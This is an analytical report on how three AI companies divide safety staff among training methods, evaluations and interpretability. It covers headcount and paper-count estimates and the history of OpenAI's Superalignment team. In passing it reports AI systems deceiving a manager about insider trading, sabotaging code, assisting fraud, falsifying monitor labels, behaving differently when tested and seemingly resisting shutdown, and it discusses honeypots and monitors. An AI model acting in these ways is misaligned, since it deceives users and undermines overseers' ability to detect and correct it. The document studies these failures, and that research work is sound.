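# How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind divide safety staff among training methods, evaluations and interpretability

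## Three kinds of safety work and the three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build some of the world's most capable AI models. Each employs safety staff, whose main job is to reduce the harm those models might do. Some work on training methods, changing how a model learns so that it behaves as its developers intend. Others run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do and inform decisions about releasing it. Still others do interpretability research, which seeks to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it.

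Each company has a limited number of safety researchers to divide among changing how models are trained, testing models, and studying how they work internally. The three companies have divided their researchers differently since about 2021, and none is known to publish a full breakdown.

### One deceptive model, three jobs

Deception is a useful example because all three kinds of staff work on it. In a 2023 experiment, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulated firm and told it to make money within the law. The model received an insider tip and traded on it. When its "manager" asked why it had made the trade, the model concealed the insider trading and gave a false explanation. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes the case alongside a more ordinary failing, chatbots that tell people what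 they seem to want to hear. Suppose a company finds that its own next model deceives people in a similar way.

Staff who work on training methods would try to train the lying away. Their standard tool is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the kinds of answers they preferred more likely. In a variant, a second AI model judges the answers against a written list of principles. Much of the daily work consists of writing or filtering examples of honest conduct, retraining a model on them, and checking whether the lying has dropped and whether anything else has broken. These staff produce datasets, grading schemes or training recipes for the people training the company's next release. At Google DeepMind, for instance, the Deep Alignment team works closely with the developers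 of Gemini, Google's main model, to get its methods into the production version, according to Shah and Farquhar (2026) in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*.

Raters can only mark down lies they notice, though, so training on their feedback may produce a model that lies more convincingly. Scalable oversight, which Google DeepMind calls "amplified oversight", covers methods of supervising models on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. In one such method, debate, two copies of a model argue and criticise each other's reasoning before a human judge. A known weakness is that a dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones, and the opponent then cannot find the one that hides the flaw. Simpler help for the judge can also backfire. Shah and Farquhar report that in DeepMind's work on fact-checking, raters did much better with evidence that an AI had gathered, but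 also showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and lower their accuracy.

An evaluator would want to know how often and how well the model lies. Evaluators build situations like the fake trading firm, run the model through them many times, read the transcripts and rule out mundane explanations for the model's behavior. Delaney and colleagues separate tests of dangerous capabilities (whether the model could fool its overseers if it tried) from alignment evaluations (whether it is inclined to try). Google DeepMind has both. Its capability tests cover stealth and situational awareness, meaning how well a model understands its own circumstances. Its alignment tests include "honeypots", realistic situations drawn from actual use in which a model has a chance to sabotage something.

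The main difficulty is that a model may recognise the test. DeepMind's staff found cases where this made Gemini behave worse rather than better, because it thought it was being tested on strategic skill. Shah and Farquhar also doubt that honeypots would catch a very competent scheming model, though honeypots might catch an early, clumsy one.

Evaluators produce scores, risk assessments and case studies. Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026", for example, presents four cases in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor other AI systems, and coached whistleblowers. The most important reader inside a company is whoever approves a release. That person usually works from a safety framework, the company's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Anthropic and OpenAI first published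 theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. Google DeepMind's job advertisement *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* lists advising executives on risk through the framework among the duties of safety staff.

Interpretability researchers would look at what happened inside the model while it produced its false excuse. Anthropic says one purpose of its interpretability team is to find problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a model whose stated reasoning differs from what it is doing. The researchers study the model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers computed as it processes text. Nobody can identify a lie just by reading these numbers, so researchers build tools to interpret them.

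A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a short list of active features. It is trained to use few features at a time while keeping enough information to reconstruct the original activity. Researchers don't choose the features in advance, but work out afterwards what each one seems to stand for, usually by collecting the passages of text that activate it most strongly. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found features in a medium-sized model that seemed to correspond to deception, power-seeking and unsafe code, and they could change the model's behaviour by turning certain features up or down. They said this showed only that the approach might plausibly become useful for safety.

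To build a linear probe, researchers first choose a property to detect, such as deception. They gather passages that people have labelled honest or deceptive, record the model's internal activity on each as numbers, and fit a simple classifier that weights the numbers and adds them into one score. A high score means the passage is probably deceptive. Probes take little work to build and little compute to run, but they depend on the labels, and it is often hard to tell whether a model that wrote something false was lying or just wrong. A probe also finds only the property its builders chose, while an SAE might find something nobody thought to look for. Still, Google DeepMind's team moved most of its effort off SAEs after mainly negative results on practical tasks.

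Some interpretability work produces findings rather than tools. DeepMind's researchers also investigate suspicious model behaviour to learn whether ill intent caused it, which they call model forensics. In one case, a model seemed to be protecting itself from being shut down, but the cause was ambiguous instructions. The main users of such findings are other safety staff, who need to know whether a model is dangerous or its prompt was badly worded.

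### Where the work overlaps

A probe that interpretability researchers build to detect deception can become part of an evaluation, if evaluators run it over their test transcripts, or a monitor, if engineers attach it to the live product. DeepMind's interpretability staff have already helped put probes into Gemini's defences against misuse, a complicated change that touched many parts of the production system. A count by team would put those researchers under interpretability, but a count by what they delivered might well put them under safeguards, the protections around a deployed model.

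Feedback training is harder to classify. Researchers developed RLHF as a safety technique, but it also makes models far more helpful to talk to, which Delaney and colleagues count as the largest benefit to the companies. Headcount therefore can't show whether a large feedback-training team is an investment in safety, in a better product, or in both. Evaluations are also hard to classify, though less so, because finding out how dangerous a model could be often means giving it extra training or better tools for the task, and developers can reuse what they learn.

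Some tools also span more than one kind of safety work. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth using in safety evaluations. The classifiers work on embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, so the method closely resembles probing, an interpretability technique, although it is used for evaluation. At Google DeepMind, interpretability researchers have built automated agents that compare two versions of a model and show colleagues who work on training what their changes did.

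### Safety staff outside research

Many people with "safety" in their job description don't do any of the three kinds of research above. Safeguards staff run the misuse classifiers and account monitoring for deployed models. Policy staff write rules for users or deal with governments. Security staff protect the company's systems and try to stop anyone from stealing the models.

A count of Anthropic's "safeguards people" could mean either the Safeguards Research Team or the broader Safeguards organisation. Anthropic announced the research team in 2025 and gave it topics such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and the monitoring of both misuse and misbehaving models. The broader organisation continued to build deployment infrastructure, put safety mechanisms in place and maintain user policies.

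Google has moved its responsibility teams more than once. In 2024, it transferred Responsible AI teams from its research division to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models, according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. It had recently moved other responsibility teams into a central Trust and Safety group, where it was also expanding AI testing. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would leave DeepMind for the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models. The headline calls it a safety team but the article calls it a responsibility team, so a count of DeepMind's safety staff could differ by roughly 90 people depending on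 which label is used.

### The three companies

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect a majority of the board, while the founders' own company holds 50.1% of the vote on most other shareholder matters. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in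 Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic lists Alignment, Interpretability, the Frontier Red Team and Societal Impacts among its research teams, and Safeguards and Policy as separate groups. The Frontier Red Team examines what models could do in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. It has been part of the Anthropic Institute, a unit led by the co-founder Jack Clark, since March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026).

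OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and still has a nonprofit foundation in its structure, though Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) judged Anthropic's legal duty "a bigger deal" than that foundation. OpenAI's safety teams are harder to list, because the company was rearranging them through the summer of 2026. In July its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new VP of Research and Safety, The Next Web reported. Saachi Jain replaced Johannes Heidecke as head of Safety Systems, the largest named part of this structure in press accounts. Heidecke's work had covered both alignment training and evaluations for catastrophic risk, so his job did not fit a single category. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks. According to The Next Web's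 *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain.

DeepMind started in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another in-house laboratory, Google Brain, in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. It is part of Alphabet's Google and has no public-benefit charter of its own. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs it, and co-founder Demis Hassabis has become its chairman, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). The main group working on the most severe risks is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most tasks). The team's areas include Deep Alignment, Language Model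 Interpretability, Amplified Oversight, Alignment Evaluations, Frontier Safety, and Agent Control and Monitorability, which develops ways to watch and restrain AI agents.

### People, computing power and attention

Companies divide computing power as well as staff among these kinds of work. Staff are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work. Researchers compete for computing power with colleagues who train and run products. Testing a new training method means training a model, perhaps dozens of times, and evaluators may want to test several saved versions of a model during its training. If a company doubles a team without increasing its share of chips, the new people may end up working on small models. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers can improve interpretability techniques without the largest models, which suggests that interpretability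 can get further with little computing power than work on training frontier models can.

Management attention, which is harder to see from outside, determines whether a safety method goes into the released model and whether a bad test result delays a launch. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that deciding what safety research to do is a smaller challenge than implementing it among the competing demands of a frontier company. Reporting lines matter because a separate team has its own management line, while embedded safety staff report through research or product managers. When OpenAI moved its Superalignment researchers into its wider research division in 2024, Holmes reported that critics saw the move as a sign that the company was not serious about safety.

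The staff, computing power and attention that a company gives to safety work need not rise and fall together. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, though this account is disputed. In early August the company slowed its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what it called a critical threshold. Preparedness existed to make such judgements. The Next Web pointed out that the order of events does not prove a connection. Still, executives acted on a dangerous-capability finding while the team's standing was in doubt.

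At Google DeepMind the mismatch is in the opposite direction. In 2024 Shah's team did much of the company's work on its safety framework. Shah and Farquhar say this work has since expanded substantially and that a large number of teams across Google now share it, so a headcount of the safety team alone would miss much of the growth.

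## Measuring the split from staff counts and published papers

Outsiders can estimate how each company divides its safety work by counting its staff or its papers, but the results vary widely. An estimate from 2025 puts the number of technical safety researchers at OpenAI at 15, while a columnist's count from March 2026 puts its safety staff at about 200. Most of that gap probably comes from who each counter included.

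### Counting people

A small research group often lists everyone who works there on its team page, but a company with thousands of employees tends to name a few leaders and describe the rest by team. LinkedIn supplies some of the missing names because many researchers list their employer and job title there, though the titles are often too general to show whether someone works on safety.

Author lists are more specific. The names on two years of a company's interpretability papers make a rough list of its interpretability researchers, mixed with some interns, outside collaborators and engineers who helped with one experiment. The list leaves out people who build test infrastructure or advise on releases and never publish. Staff can supply those names, and the best-known count of departures from OpenAI in 2024 came from a former employee. But an insider usually knows one part of a company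 well and has a personal view of who counts as a safety researcher.

Job advertisements are a newer source. *Leading AI companies*, a data page from the research group Epoch AI, has a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings and a database that includes company staff figures. Adverts show where a company wants to grow and can reveal unannounced plans. Epoch AI found seven robotics roles at OpenAI and nine at Google DeepMind, and inferred from the wording that DeepMind was building a humanoid robot. The same method could track openings for evaluators or interpretability researchers, but it would reveal little about how many a company already employs, and the daily archive doesn't cover Google DeepMind.

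*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, an online post covering 70 organisations worldwide, is the fullest public attempt to count safety researchers by organisation. It puts 40 full-time equivalents (FTEs) at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These 85 make up about 14% of the 604 counted at organisations still active in 2025.

All three figures are rough outside estimates. The author told a reader that they came from checking each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then making "an intuitive guess". For the big companies, the author also read their research agendas and estimated how many people the work would need. The count covers only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. It leaves out people such as an engineer who spends a third of the week on safety tests, and the author acknowledged that there could be many of them.

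The post is almost no help in measuring the division between training methods, evaluations and interpretability, because it gives each organisation a single label. Anthropic's is "interpretability", OpenAI's is "LLM safety" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind chatbots), and Google DeepMind's is "misc technical AI safety research", a mixed category that includes scalable oversight and resistance to jailbreaks. The post's totals by category therefore count all 40 people at Anthropic as interpretability researchers, including any who work on training methods. These 40 make up about a third of the interpretability staff in the whole dataset.

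The labels are even less reliable for evaluations. Only the independent testers METR and Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute have that label, with 100 FTEs between them. Taken literally, the labels imply that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no evaluators in 2025, but OpenAI had its Preparedness team that year.

Readers also thought the totals were too low. One was surprised at how few people the dataset showed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another believed that DeepMind's safety team had already passed 40. A third noticed that the author's figures for past years kept rising. In the 2022 version, the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016; in the 2025 version, it had more than 100 that year. The commenter calculated that if current figures rose the same way, the true number would be 50% to 100% higher than the estimate. If that increase were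 the same for each company, there would be 60 to 80 people at Anthropic, 45 to 60 at Google DeepMind and 23 to 30 at OpenAI.

That correction is questionable, though. The author replied that some of the increase came from adding organisations and some from a change in the model. In the 2022 version, each organisation started with one researcher and grew steadily. The 2025 version gives every organisation its present size from the year it began, so it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010 and 40 at Anthropic in 2021. The author agreed that the early totals were too high. The post's growth curves therefore can't show how any of the three companies expanded its safety staff.

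The comparison with smaller organisations is a better reason to suspect an undercount. The dataset lists 31 people at METR, one more than at Google DeepMind, and 50 at the AI Security Institute, ten more than at Anthropic. Those comparisons might be right, but anyone counting from team pages and visible output will find nearly everyone at a small organisation that lists its staff and miss more people at a large company that doesn't.

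*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts non-technical work, such as policy and governance, in a separate table. That table lists 10 FTEs each for OpenAI and DeepMind but omits Anthropic, even though Anthropic has a policy group. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected to the uneven treatment of the leading companies. The author explained in the comments that the figures for non-technical organisations were based on a guess at the fraction of each one's staff who worked on AI safety.

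A later estimate is much higher. It comes from Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, which calls its staff figures a rough estimate. According to a summary of the column, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted roughly 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. That was about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people the four companies employed. OpenAI had around 200 of the 373, and xAI had two or three.

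Subtraction leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, against 70 in the 2025 analysis. Hiring might explain much of that difference, since Anthropic was growing very fast. OpenAI is much less likely to have gone from 15 safety researchers to 200 in about a year. The 200 probably includes people who work on safeguards or product safety, whom the 2025 analysis left out. Nobody can check this from the published totals because, as Mentat complains, the count has no stated definition of safety work.

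### Company totals and the safety share

Calculating the share of staff who work on safety also requires total headcount, which has changed quickly. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had grown from 85 to 300 employees within a year, while OpenAI had grown from 375 in February to 770. The article's funding totals suggest that the year was 2023. Palazzolo put Anthropic at around 3,000 people in *Anthropic*, an organisation chart last updated in May 2026. The Information put OpenAI at roughly 4,500 in July 2026.

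The most authoritative total staff count for Anthropic comes from the registration statement it filed on 26 October 2026. The company had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' report on the filing, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

| Date | Company | Employees | Kind of figure |
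|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 (year inferred) | Anthropic | 85 | Press report |
| Later in 2023 (year inferred) | Anthropic | 300 | Press report |
| End of 2024 | Anthropic | about 940 | Press report of company figures |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | about 3,000 | Press report |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | more than 2,500 | Press report |
| 30 September 2026 | Anthropic | about 5,300 | Press report of company filing |
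| February 2023 (year inferred) | OpenAI | 375 | Press report |
| Later in 2023 (year inferred) | OpenAI | 770 | Press report |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | about 4,500 | Press report |

The August figure of "more than 2,500" comes from *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). It is consistent with the 5,300 people Anthropic had five weeks later, but it was probably out of date when it appeared, since the organisation chart had already shown a higher number in May. Dividing by it would have roughly doubled Anthropic's calculated safety share.

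Google DeepMind is missing from the table because it is a unit of Alphabet and does not file its own registration statement. Anthropic's 5,300 is a company-wide total, and EconoTimes did not report how many of those people work on safety. The safety shares below are therefore inferences that combine a total from one source with an estimate of safety staff from another, often from a different year.

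| Company and definition of safety staff | Safety staff | All employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: technical safety researchers (2025 estimate) | 15 | 4,500 (July 2026) | 0.3% |
| OpenAI: technical researchers plus governance staff (2025 estimates) | 25 | 4,500 (July 2026) | 0.6% |
| OpenAI: everyone in the March 2026 newspaper count | about 200 | 4,500 (July 2026) | 4.4% |
| Anthropic: technical safety researchers (2025 estimate) | 40 | 940 (end of 2024) | 4.3% |
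| Anthropic: technical safety researchers (2025 estimate) | 40 | 5,300 (September 2026) | 0.8% |

With the same total workforce, OpenAI's share ranges from 0.3% to 4.4% depending on who is counted. Anthropic's share also varies widely with the date used for its total workforce. The same 40 people are 4.3% of the company at the end of 2024 and 0.8% in September 2026, but this drop reflects only the company's growth, because the calculation leaves out any safety researchers Anthropic hired in between. Showing a real fall in the share would require two counts of safety staff, made in the same way at different dates, and no such pair is public.

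Google DeepMind's number also depends on who counts as safety staff. The 2025 analysis gives 30 technical researchers, or 40 people including governance staff. Adding the responsibility team of roughly 90 people would bring the count to as many as 130. A comparison between companies is fair only if it treats such teams the same way, and the published counts rarely give enough detail to check this.

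Even a perfect staff count would leave out most of the spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, nearly three times the $3.152 billion it spent on personnel, according to the same report of its filing.

### Counting papers

Unlike a staff list, a paper describes the work, so a reader can tell whether it is about training or testing without guessing from a job title. Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) made the most useful count of papers for the three companies. Their corrected dataset, finalised in September 2024, contains 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024. Faulty code had left relevant papers out of the original count.

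The researchers drew up 11 categories of work after reading existing research agendas and consulting experts. They then searched the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search a large public archive of preprints for safety-related words in titles. To qualify, a paper had to be relevant to making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. It also had to be published on one of the companies' websites or have a first author who gave one of the companies as an affiliation. The researchers used each paper's title and abstract to put it in the one category that fitted best, then had a language model check their choices and changed some as a result.

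The largest category, "enhancing human feedback", has 31 papers and includes RLHF and scalable oversight methods such as debate. Mechanistic interpretability has 19 papers and safety evaluations has 9.

The remaining 21 papers are harder to place. Ten concern robustness, meaning how well a model holds up on unusual or hostile inputs. Three are about whether models seek power, and three are about making models honest. Two cover unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, and two cover fundamentally safer ways to build AI. The last one is about "model organisms", which are models that researchers make deceptive or otherwise flawed to study the flaw. The other two categories, multi-agent safety and the control of untrusted AIs, have no papers.

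The papers can be sorted into training, evaluations and interpretability strictly or broadly. A strict count includes only the three categories that clearly match and leaves out the other 21 papers. A broad count includes every paper. It places robustness, unlearning and safety by design under training, because work on them mostly aims to change the model. Power-seeking and model organisms count as evaluations, since that work mostly studies how models behave. Honest AI falls under interpretability because several of its methods examine a model's internal activity.

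These choices are reasonable, but others could be defended. Some honesty research involves questioning a model and looking for patterns in its answers, which has little to do with its internal workings. Robustness is the most debatable category because it includes both training a model on hostile inputs, which changes the model, and searching for inputs that break it, which is closer to testing. Counting the ten robustness papers as evaluations and keeping the rest of the broad reading gives a third result.

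| Kind of work | Strict reading | Broad reading | Broad reading, with robustness as evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | 31 (39%) | 45 (56%) | 35 (44%) |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | 22 (28%) | 22 (28%) |
| Evaluations | 9 (11%) | 13 (16%) | 23 (29%) |
| Other | 21 (26%) | 0 | 0 |

Training methods lead in every column. Evaluations come last unless robustness counts as testing, in which case they have one more paper than interpretability. This ranking doesn't show that evaluations are neglected, since it depends on how one sorts ten papers.

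The lead for training methods also needs careful interpretation, because the human-feedback category ranges from RLHF, which has commercial benefits, to debate, which remains largely experimental. There is no breakdown of the 31 papers by method.

All these percentages combine the three companies. According to the study's discussion, Anthropic produced 12 of 17 interpretability papers, but the total elsewhere in the study is 19, so the 17 may be left over from the uncorrected version. With 19 papers, Anthropic's share would be between 63% and 74%, depending on how many of the two extra papers it produced. Anthropic therefore published most of the three companies' interpretability work in this period, which Delaney and colleagues suggested might reflect its history and values more than commercial incentives.

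That fits the label "interpretability" in the 2025 staff analysis, but the two aren't independent evidence, because the staff analysis was also based on what organisations had published. The figure of 12 of 17 compares Anthropic with its rivals on one subject. It doesn't show that most of Anthropic's safety researchers worked on interpretability, because a company can lead a small field with a minority of its staff.

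In a larger and broader study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The papers came from five companies (the three discussed here, plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini model to help decide which papers qualified and to sort them into eight subcategories. They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with particular risks, such as medicine, finance and misinformation.

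Of the 1,178 papers, 383 had company authors and 795 came from universities. The study's table lists another 2,157 company papers and 6,104 university papers on generative AI, bringing the total to 9,439. Safety and reliability therefore made up about 15% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The gap is modest, and paper counts don't show how many people did the work.

Strauss and colleagues' main finding was that company research increasingly concentrated on model alignment and on testing and evaluation, both of which happen before a product reaches the public. Interest in problems that appear in use, such as bias, had faded, and by the end of the period only the universities were giving ethics and bias any attention. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or business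 liabilities like copyright.

This is some evidence that training and testing made up a growing share of published safety work, but it is weak evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI in particular. The researchers credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. OpenAI had 64 papers on generative AI in general and Anthropic had 62, together about 8% of the 1,527 from the five companies. Their share of the safety papers may well be larger, but a trend in "corporate" research could still come more from Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft than from either of them.

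The two paper counts also overlap. Strauss and colleagues took some of their company papers from the IAPS dataset, partly because the research database they used contained nothing from Anthropic. Where the studies agree about Anthropic or OpenAI, they may be counting the same papers.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, posted in January 2026, is the most recent of the three publication studies and tried to measure how much of each company's output concerns safety at all. It covered 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. A Google model read only the titles and estimated how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The author fitted a curve for each company to see how the safety share changed over time.

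Anthropic's share fell clearly, OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. The fall at Anthropic surprised the author, who had expected the company's reputation for safety to show up in its publications. However, the uncertainty ranges around the curves overlapped or nearly did, and the author doubted that the measure closely tracked actual research effort. The study also suggests that Anthropic's share may have fallen only because its product staff had started posting more.

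Readers found a more basic problem with the study, which had searched Anthropic's main research page but missed a separate site where its alignment researchers post much of their work. One reader listed more than a dozen posts that appeared only there, and the author accepted that the study needed a second version. The dataset had 86 Anthropic items, so missing that many posts could change the result. If alignment researchers were increasingly posting on their own site, their share of the main page would have fallen even while they published more.

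Google DeepMind's low share has a similar weakness, because the company publishes a great deal of scientific work unconnected with its main AI models, which makes safety look small by comparison. None of the three companies publishes much about how it makes its best models more capable, so a large part of each company's research goes uncounted, and the size of that part differs between them. The study is therefore a poor guide to which company does most on safety, and it doesn't separate training, evaluations and interpretability.

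### Why paper counts mislead about staff

Paper counts probably miss evaluators more than any other group. Much of their work goes into internal risk assessments and into system cards, the documents that companies release with new models to report test results. The IAPS study left out research that companies shared in forms other than papers, and Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards. A team could spend months testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge, influence the decision to release it, and add nothing to either count. The 9 evaluation papers out of 80 are best read as a minimum for the attention that testing received.

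Interpretability has the opposite bias. Delaney and colleagues note that it is relatively unproblematic to publish, while some robustness research could show attackers how to get round a company's defences. Companies may also keep safety research private if it makes models more capable, because competitors could use it. A team studying a model's internal features could therefore publish far more papers than an equally large team hardening the model against jailbreaks. For this reason, interpretability's 24% of papers probably overstates its share of staff, though nobody can say by how much.

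Companies also differ in how readily they publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* says OpenAI seemed to set a higher bar for a blog post than Anthropic did. It also cites acquaintances at Google DeepMind who said that safety researchers there found it harder to get permission to publish. The DeepMind claim is hearsay and wouldn't support a firm conclusion by itself, but it suggests how the comparison could mislead. A company that tightened its publication rules would seem to be cutting safety research even if every researcher stayed in the same job.

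The rules for including papers can exclude a whole team's work. The IAPS study found no papers on multi-agent safety, which concerns risks that arise when AI systems interact. Yet DeepMind had a Game Theory and Multi-Agent team, and its staff had published relevant research, including a set of cooperation tests called Melting Pot. The study excluded these papers for reasons such as a first author from outside the company or a title without the right keywords. Delaney and colleagues say their count of zero understates the companies' work on the subject.

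The IAPS dataset counts only DeepMind before April 2023 and the merged Google DeepMind afterward. It therefore omits a safety paper that a Google Brain researcher wrote in 2022 but includes a similar one the same person wrote at Google DeepMind in 2024. Part of any increase in DeepMind's safety papers over the period could come from the merger, even if nobody changed what they were working on.

Paper counts can also misrepresent how staff are divided because some groups publish more papers per person than others. Suppose a company has 12 people building one difficult interpretability tool and three people studying human feedback. If the larger group publishes one long paper and the smaller group publishes four short ones, human feedback accounts for 80% of the papers but 20% of the staff. Splitting credit among authors, as Strauss and colleagues did, makes comparisons between institutions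 fairer when they share a paper. It wouldn't change the percentages here, because all the authors work for the same company and each paper still counts as one.

Practical work widens the mismatch between staff counts and paper counts, because engineering such as the DeepMind interpretability researchers' work on probes for Gemini can take months without leading to a paper. If a company moves interpretability staff from open-ended research to building tools for its products, its paper count may drop while its interpretability headcount stays the same.

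Papers also reflect staffing only after a delay. Research published in early 2024 might have begun in 2023, under a manager who has since left or on a team that no longer exists. The IAPS data run to July 2024. By then OpenAI had moved its Superalignment researchers into its wider research division, but IAPS counts papers from both before and after the move as OpenAI papers, without distinguishing them.

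The studies also stop well before the present. Strauss and colleagues' data end in March 2025 and the title study's at the end of that year, so none of the three covers OpenAI's reorganisation of its safety teams in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, which may have changed how it divides its effort. Priorities can change quickly. The IAPS researchers found no papers from the three companies on controlling untrusted AIs, meaning ways to stop a model from doing damage even if it tries to. Two years later, Agent Control and Monitorability was one of the named areas of Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team.

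## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, gave it a four-year goal and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Companies seldom say in advance how much they will commit to one area of safety research. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, ten months after creating it.

OpenAI announced a reserved share of computing power for Superalignment and a deadline for its work. A reserved share can protect long-term research, because the researchers don't have to compete with product teams for chips every few months, and a public deadline makes it harder for a company to drop the work quietly. But according to people who knew the team, it still had to ask for chips like everyone else and often didn't get them.

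### The plan

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI thought such AI could arrive within the decade and said that nobody knew how to control it. It expected RLHF to stop working reliably once models understood their tasks far better than the people judging their answers.

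OpenAI worded its pledge of computing power, or "compute", in two ways. At the top of the announcement, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. OpenAI called the new team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, which later mattered in the argument over who was supposed to get the 20%.

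Sutskever and Leike wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and run it on a huge scale rather than rely on a small group of people to solve the problem by hand. The system would work out how to align a slightly better successor, which would do the same for the next one. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Leike said he expected ordinary progress in AI to automate running experiments. His team would have to automate the harder part, such as deciding which experiments were worth running. If AI did 99% of the tasks, each human researcher could do about a hundred times as much work. The team had already tried GPT-4 as a research assistant and found it not very useful.

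This plan is why the team needed so many chips. Leike said its aim was to "turn compute into alignment", so that buying more processors would produce more safety research. He described 20% as a compromise, large enough to show that OpenAI was serious but small enough to leave sufficient compute for training new models.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, raised a common objection with Leike. An AI system that can solve alignment must be creative, good at planning and knowledgeable about how AI systems go wrong, so it may already be dangerous. People would then have to solve most of the problem before they could use the system safely. Leike replied that nobody knows the order in which models will acquire these skills, and that researchers can test separately for the frightening ones, such as lying coherently or copying themselves out of the company's computers. He also thought the assistant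 could work on small, self-contained tasks without long-term goals. Filan doubted this, since choosing the next experiment seems to require an understanding of the whole project. Leike answered that people would supply the broader goals and judge each suggestion. That works only as long as people can recognise a good suggestion. The team closed before it had a system good enough to test the idea.

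### The size of the team

Leike said in an interview that the team had about 20 people in July 2023 and might have 30 by the end of the year. He thought it was unlikely to pass 100 within the four years. These are informal company statements from a manager. The count of about 25 people when the team closed comes from a press report.

Superalignment grew out of an older alignment team split between "practical alignment", which had concentrated on GPT-4, and "scalable alignment", which studied problems that more capable models might cause later. After ChatGPT became a major product, the practical work spread to many other teams, and the scalable alignment half became Superalignment. Most of the old team joined it, according to a post by Leike described in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

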